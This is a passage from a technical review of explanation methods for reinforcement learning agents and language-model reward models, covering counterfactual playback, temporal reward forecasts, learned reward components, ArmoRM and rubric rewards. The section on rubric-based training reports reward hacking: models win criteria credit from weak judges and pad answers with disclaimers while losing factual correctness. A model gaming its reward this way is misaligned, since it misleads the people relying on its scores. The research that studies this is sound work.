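3. Return the simulation to the original state and continue with the best action.
4. Show both paths in the same video, with the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle.

They did this throughout 200 simulated drives for each agent and chose four scenarios to show people. They scored each state *s* by comparing where the two paths ended:

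$$I(s)=\big|V(s_{\text{chosen}})-V(s_{\text{alternative}})\big|$$

Here *V* is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, and the two states on the right are the ones the car reaches after seven steps on each path. They had also considered choosing states by the gap between the actions' Q-values, but this worked badly for this purpose. In the states with the largest gaps, the agent had such a strong reason to return to its original path that the two videos looked almost the same.

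However, their score does not reflect what happens along the way. Suppose the Good Citizen, which earns 8 points a step in the right-most lane, leaves that lane on the alternative path and returns by the seventh step. The two paths end in nearly the same state, so the scenario scores close to zero, even though it shows the agent giving up the reward it values most.

### What people learned from the playback

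Amitai and colleagues tested COViz with three driving agents. One had the same reward weights for speed, lane changes and the right-most lane as the Good Citizen, and another had the same weights as Fast and Furious. The third earned the most for changing lanes. Participants judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized, and the table shows the proportion of correct answers.

| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
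|---|---|---|
| Clips without explanations | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward breakdowns | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz with reward breakdowns | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, participants scored significantly higher with COViz and reward breakdowns combined than with either alone, and the difference between COViz and breakdowns was not significant. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and the second had 49. In the second study, each participant saw all three kinds of explanation, one per agent, and the combination always came last, so practice could have raised its score. Practice could not explain the result in the first study because each participant saw only one kind of display.

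The video may not account for all of the improvement. As Amitai and colleagues describe the displays, the breakdown alone had bars only for the chosen action, while the combination also had bars for the alternative. People who saw the combination could therefore work out the reward differences, but the breakdown group could not. A fifth group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much the video added.

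There are also good reasons to think that the video helped. The charts had no bar for collisions, although a crash cost every agent 3 points, so only the video could show that an alternative was dangerous. The combination improved results most for an agent whose two main priorities were hard to separate, because a car often has to change lanes to reach the right-most one. (The researchers describe this agent as putting lane changes first, but it has the Good Citizen's weights, which put the right-most lane first.)

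How much the explanations helped depended on which states people saw. Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with states sampled from ordinary driving. When the states were informative, COViz, reward breakdowns and the combination of the two all helped, with no significant difference between them. When the states were less informative, people who saw only COViz or only breakdowns did worse than a coin toss, and only those who saw both did better. The researchers seem to use "coin toss" loosely to mean random guessing, since they also describe the scores of 0.42 and 0.45 in the first study as better than random.

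This is a serious limitation for anyone who plans to show users whichever states come up. On an empty road, an agent that has to change lanes can change back at once, so the video shows two cars following almost the same path. The bars may not help much either, because the two actions have similar consequences. In the earlier highway experiment by Septon and colleagues, the choice of states made no significant difference to people who saw the bars. The two results may differ because some ordinary states are much more informative than others, and each experiment used only a few.

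In the second study, 57 per cent of participants liked COViz best and 53 per cent liked the combination least, even though participants did best with the combination. Amitai and colleagues suspect that it gave people too much to think about, and one participant called it too confusing. They suggest letting users reveal the information gradually. In the first study, average satisfaction was highest for clips without explanations, which produced the lowest score, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

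COViz shows viewers something about other states, because the forced action can put the car in a position it would rarely reach by itself, and viewers can watch how it drives from there. But they see only seven steps after a single change. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can often undo one action easily, and propose forcing a sequence of actions instead.

As in the earlier highway experiment, the questions were about the order of the reward weights, so the score of 0.64 doesn't show how well people could predict the agent's behaviour in new traffic. A participant could correctly answer that an agent gave more weight to the right-most lane than to speed, and still not know whether it would stay behind a slow lorry to remain in that lane.

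### When the rewards arrive

A playback shows the order of events in only one possible future. A Q-value averages over all possible futures, but it combines every future step into one number. Two recent methods keep this average and split it by time.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, call their method temporal reward decomposition. It uses the same property of averages that allows a Q-value to be split by component:

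$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+h}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\right]$$

Each term is the discounted reward the agent expects *h* steps from now. In the paper's introductory example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
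| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down, past the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because most of the coins come sooner than the chest. The drone prefers earlier rewards, but an ordinary breakdown would have one bar for treasure and one for coins, so a reader could easily conclude that the drone prefers coins.

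The agent learns these numbers by comparing its forecasts from one step to the next. If it expects a reward in five steps, then after taking one step it should expect the same reward in four. Training moves each number towards γ times the next state's number for one step sooner. It moves the first number towards the reward the agent actually receives, and an extra number at the end covers all rewards beyond the chart.

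Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents in this way. Training was about 10 per cent slower, and the new agents scored at least as well as the originals in the three games tested. In one state from Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared firing now with doing nothing. The forecast reward came sooner for firing than for doing nothing, and after those rewards the two forecasts were the same. An RDX would show only that firing was slightly better. The timed forecasts suggest that this is because the agent will probably fire a moment later if it doesn't fire now.

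The forecasts also showed how uncertain the agent was. In Space Invaders, it expected to hit an alien every eight or nine steps. The forecast had sharp peaks for the first two hits, at steps 6 and 15, but the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40 because small delays add up.

These charts covered 40 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. For an agent that earns rewards at a steady rate, about two thirds of the Q-value comes from later steps, and that share would all be in the extra number at the end. Towers and colleagues offer a way to look further ahead by grouping several steps together. With five steps in each group, the same 40 numbers would cover 200 steps and leave only about 13 per cent of the Q-value in the extra number, but the timing would be less precise.

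### Probabilities in place of points

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, go a step further and forecast events as well as rewards. If *w*<sub>c</sub> is the reward weight of an event, as before, and *P*<sub>h,c</sub> is the probability of that event *h* steps from now, then

$$Q_c(s,a)=w_c\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h P_{h,c}(s,a).$$

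These probabilities add up to the count *n*<sub>c</sub>, which an ordinary bar doesn't show. A chart of them shows how many events the agent expects and when. In the invented maze game, the pill bar of 60 from early in the level could become a row of 91 steps, each with a near-certain pill, followed by steps with none. Unlike an ordinary breakdown, this chart would let a viewer see that the pills would run out and that a chart from near the end of the level would look very different.

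The viewer still couldn't tell which way the agent would turn at a fork with 4 extra pills on one side and 0.3 ghosts at stake on the other. The forecast covers the agent's expected path, which may not include such a fork.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method with a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them off. It earns 10 points for the pickup and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 1 point for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Each move uses a unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. The researchers compared two states that differed only in how much fuel the taxi had.

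| Event | Most likely steps with 10 units of fuel | Most likely steps with 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuel | Probably not at all | 4 to 12 |
| Pick up the passenger | 4 to 5 | 18 to 23 |
| Drop off the passenger | 9 to 11 | 23 to 29 |

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight for the passenger, but with 9 it refuels first. Together, the two charts show a threshold in the taxi's behaviour, so they give information about how it acts in more than one state. However, the researchers found the threshold by comparing two well-chosen states, and it probably changes with the taxi's position, since a longer trip needs more fuel.

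The chart for 10 units does contain a hint, which is a small probability of refuelling. Ruggeri and colleagues explain that the taxi heads for the gas station if traffic delays it early on. They could work this out because they knew the simulation's rules. The chart shows how likely each event is, but not what would trigger it or which events tend to happen together.

In another state, the timed forecast showed that the taxi's best action had a roughly even chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The alternative was about as risky and took longer. A designer might conclude from this that the taxi should have refuelled much earlier. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel.

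They also calculated the exact probabilities and compared them with the learned ones. For drop-offs after the actions the taxi chose, the typical error was between 1 and 2 percentage points, and the largest error averaged 12 points over ten training runs. For the actions it rejected, the largest error averaged 44 points. The researchers concluded that the forecasts were accurate, which is fair on average, but any comparison of two actions includes at least one that the agent rejected. The average error is probably also lower because it includes many future steps on which a drop-off is almost impossible and therefore easy to predict.

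Neither Towers and colleagues nor Ruggeri and colleagues tested their charts on users. A simple experiment would be to show people the taxi's forecast with 10 units of fuel and ask what the taxi would do with 9. The forecast gives them little reason to expect a completely different plan, so many would probably say it would still go straight to the passenger.

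## Does the method work when the reward is not a readable sum?

The taxi's reward was easy to split because its designer had written it as a list of events, each with a number of points. Reward decomposition needs a list like this. The components have to add up to the total reward, and the person reading the bars has to understand what each component stands for.

Some rewards are not sums. Suppose a driving agent's reward is its speed multiplied by a comfort rating between 0 and 1. At 20 metres per second with a rating of 0.5, it earns 10 points, and there is no correct way to divide them between speed and comfort. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but an agent trained on the logarithms has a different goal and may drive differently. Other rewards have only one part. If a chess program earns 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise, its breakdown would have a single bar.

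### Splitting one bar

The same total can be written as many sums, and the choice changes the explanation. Merging the delivery robot's progress and fuel components shortened its minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), and splitting a component can lengthen it. Suppose the designer separates fuel burned on hills from fuel burned on flat ground. Compared with action 2, action 1 loses 8 more points for fuel on hills but 2 fewer for fuel on flat ground.

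| | One fuel component | Two fuel components |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel difference | −6 | −8 on hills, +2 on flat ground |
| Total disadvantage of action 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Advantages in the MSX | Progress, comfort | Progress, comfort, fuel on flat ground |
| Disadvantages in the MSX | Fuel | Fuel on hills, damage |

Progress and comfort together give 8 points, which is more than 7 but less than 9. Action 1 still burns more fuel, but the second explanation includes saving fuel as a reason for taking it. Damage, which was too small to appear in the first explanation, also appears in the second. Both explanations are correct for the components they use.

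Some splits add up correctly but make no sense. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *RD2* that, in a game where the agent looks for treasure and avoids a monster, one could divide the reward into two equal halves, or add any function of the agent's position to one part and subtract it from the other. With the second trick, a designer could produce almost any chart. Suppose the route for action 1 crosses a bridge, and the designer moves 10 points from "progress" to "comfort" at each crossing. Ignoring discounting, the progress difference falls from +5 to −5 and the comfort difference rises from +3 to +13. Comfort alone now outweighs every disadvantage. The totals and the robot's choice do not change, so checking that the bars add up would not reveal that the labels are wrong.

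### Learning the components from the total

Lin and colleagues wanted a program to find a sensible split by itself, mainly so that agents would learn faster. Their neural network receives only the total reward and has to predict it as a sum of sub-rewards. It predicts each sub-reward from a masked copy of the state, in which it has dimmed the parts it doesn't need. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

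$$L=\alpha L_{\text{sum}}+\beta L_{\text{mini}}+\gamma L_{\text{div}}$$

The first penalty is for sub-rewards that don't add up to the total, the second is for masks that let through too much of the state, and the third is for masks that let through the same parts of the state. Here α, β and γ are only the weights of the penalties. Splitting the reward into equal halves incurs large second and third penalties, because both halves need the whole state.

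In the treasure game, the agent gained 2 points for reaching the treasure and lost 2 for hitting the monster. If it did both at once, the total was zero, the same as if nothing had happened. The network still predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

The results were less clear-cut in the Atari game Gopher, where the agent earns points for filling holes and for catching the gopher. The table shows the values from Lin and colleagues' published examples.

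| Event | Actual reward | Ground component | Gopher component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Catching the gopher | 0.80 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

The gopher component clearly separates the two events, but the ground component is about twice as large when the agent catches the gopher as when it fills a hole. Someone who took the "ground" label literally would think the agent had earned points for digging it hadn't done.

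*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* builds on this approach and also tries to remove irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the score display. One version, R-Mask, learns the sub-rewards from the total. The table shows its estimates for three moves in a small treasure-and-monster grid with the same rewards.

| Move | Treasure component | Monster component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
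| Right, to the treasure | 2.29 | −0.29 | 2.00 |
| Left, to the monster | 0.29 | −2.19 | −1.90 |
| Up, to neither | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.02 |

On every move, the treasure component is about 0.3 too high and the monster component is 0.2 to 0.3 too low, so the errors nearly cancel in the sum. Within each component, however, the small errors accumulate, because a Q-value adds up many steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, an extra 0.3 points on every step of a long episode would add about 6 points to the treasure bar, three times what the treasure is worth. Much of this excess would cancel in a comparison of two actions, unless one of them ended the episode sooner.

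The paper also tested how often an agent chose the same action when it saw only the masked picture as when it saw the full one. With R-Mask, the choices matched 85 per cent of the time in Gopher but only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. A version without the penalties for large or overlapping masks reached 88 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks let nearly everything through, so they explained very little.

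R-Mask's ghost and power-pill masks often looked alike. The paper attributes this to the rules of the game, since eating ghosts earns points only after Pacman has eaten a power pill, and calls it a violation of additivity. Strictly speaking, the points still add up, but the rules break the assumption that each kind of reward depends on its own part of the state.

Neither paper tested whether people could name the learned components. The researchers chose the names after looking at the masks and predicted rewards for games whose scoring rules they already knew. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that some of its interpretations are subjective and leaves a user study for future work. With an unfamiliar reward, a person would see only unlabelled bars and highlighted pictures. In the earlier Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, many participants made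 little use of highlights even though the game was familiar.

### Scoring a finished response

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's judgements, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model gives only one number, so it can be hard to tell when the model is rewarding length rather than helpfulness.

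Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced a reward model called ArmoRM that gives several scores. It predicts ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gating layer, reads only the prompt and sets the weight of each attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the total score is

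$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k} g_k(x)\,r'_k(x,y),$$

where *g*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of attribute *k* and *r′*<sub>k</sub> is its adjusted score. The adjustment subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, because most attributes gave higher scores to longer responses. The researchers chose the multiples so that the adjusted scores had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The bar labelled "helpfulness" therefore shows helpfulness minus a penalty for length, and a reader who doesn't know this could mistake a long, helpful answer for an unhelpful one.

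ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6. ArmoRM's total was therefore more accurate, but this doesn't show that its 19 separate scores were right or that people could use them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that weak attribute scores can make a combined system perform worse than a single score when it has to pick the best of several responses.

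Developers still use the design. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a reward model for Turkish legal text that combines five quality scores, with weights that depend on the area of law and the type of question. The paper presents the separate scores as a way for practitioners to see what drives an assessment.

### Why the model wrote it

If we treat a whole response as one action, no action follows it, so its Q-value equals its reward. Subtracting one response's weighted attribute scores from another's then gives a proper reward difference explanation of why the *reward model* ranked one above the other.

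The language model writes its response one word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities that training has adjusted, not by making this comparison. The reward model usually isn't running while it writes. As with a robot whose actor network picks the action, the scores affect behaviour only through past training. But the robot's critic estimates the value of each action the robot could take, whereas ArmoRM scores the text after the language model has finished it.

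A high correctness score therefore doesn't show that the model included a claim because it was correct. The model may have repeated a phrase that was common in the text it first learned from, and might have written the same sentence without any reinforcement learning.

Some systems are an exception because they generate several responses, score them all and show the user the one with the highest score. In that case, the breakdown explains why the system selected that response, but not why the language model wrote it.

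### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced fixed attributes with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. A second language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all of them:

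$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common error has a weight of 0.9.

The explicit sum is readable, but it did not give the best results. In the most successful version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which has no components to display. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, this version improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues describe the explicit sum as easier to interpret but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to developers.

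Training compares 16 responses to the same prompt. A criterion that all 16 meet adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect which responses the model learns to favour, just as the arrival bar didn't affect the delivery robot's choice. A chart for one response can't show whether a criterion had an effect, because it leaves out the other 15.

Each bar also depends on the judge being right. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked the judges' decisions against a panel of three stronger models. They looked at criteria that the judge had marked as newly met since the previous check. The table shows how many of these the whole panel rejected, by rubric weight.

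| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

A common mistake was to accept a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. By the end of training with the weak judge, most entries in a chart of newly met criteria would have been wrong.

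Even accurate bars can't show what the rubric leaves out. After the model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred its responses to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded a response for *including* something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A chart could therefore show that a long answer met many criteria but have no bar for an error it contained.

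The panel consisted of language models, so it may share some of the judges' blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, and they note that their analysis doesn't prove that the bias towards inclusion caused the decline.

The language model in this experiment saw the prompt but not the rubric when it wrote its responses. If it ended an answer with advice to see a doctor, and the rubric had a criterion for that, the chart would credit the sentence to safety. But *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can meet such criteria by adding a standard disclaimer, without real reasoning about safety. This model may have learned to do so from thousands of other prompts.

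In some recent methods, the rubric also changes during training. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every step so that the model can't learn to exploit a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's own responses to adapt the rubric during training. A chart based on the final rubric may then describe a reward that did little to shape the model's habits.

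### From one prompt to the next

Wang, Xiong and colleagues let ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt because safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, but hardly at all for a maths problem. The table gives an invented example of how this affects a breakdown. For both prompts, a cautious response scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, while a direct response scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness.

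| Prompt | Safety weight | Helpfulness weight | Cautious response | Direct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cleaning products | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Solving an equation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The cautious response wins on the first prompt and loses on the second. In the invented maze game, the weights were the same in every state, so an observer could work them out by combining evidence from several states. Here the weights vary with the prompt, so someone who learns that safety counts four times as much as helpfulness for the cleaning products prompt still doesn't know how much safety counts for the equation prompt, even if the chart prints the weights next to the bars.

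Rubrics make charts even harder to compare, because the criteria also change from prompt to prompt. A criterion about blood volume in pregnancy has no counterpart in a question about planets. Even an "essential" criterion doesn't have a fixed value, since the reward is divided by the rubric's total weight. It is worth 0.20 when the total weight is 5, but about 0.07 when the total is 14. Gunjal and colleagues tried one fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, which would have made charts comparable, but it performed worse because it missed what individual prompts required.

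A developer can calculate ArmoRM's weights for thousands of prompts without generating any responses, because the gating layer reads only the prompt. But a table of weights doesn't show what each component rewards. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, make this point about reward models that learn their own unlabelled components. Earlier work had described each component by the prompts on which it had the most weight. They instead multiply the weight by the difference between the component's scores for two responses:

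$$\Delta c_k=g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big]$$

This is a reward difference for a pair of responses. For each of 20 components, a language model was asked to describe the pattern in the ten pairs with the largest values. On data from Reddit, it described one component as "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". On a more general dataset, it gave three components exactly the same description, adherence to a required output format.

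The new method chose pairs that better represented the full model's decisions. On the Reddit data, a component and the full model favoured the same response in about 93 per cent of the method's top pairs, compared with 78 per cent when the researchers chose examples from the same model by weight alone. But removing the component changed the full model's choice in only about 8 per cent of the new method's top pairs. Even where a component contributed most, the other components alone would usually have led to the same choice.

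Five people then rated the examples and descriptions for a sample of components, and gave the new method the highest marks for coherence and description quality. They judged whether the descriptions fitted the examples, not whether the descriptions helped them predict anything. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses no fixed components, and checks each explanation by adding or removing a feature of a response and seeing whether the score changes as expected. This tests the explanation against the reward model, but not whether a person can use it. There appears to be no published study in which people saw a breakdown by attribute or rubric criterion and then tried to predict how the reward model would score new responses, or what the language model would write.
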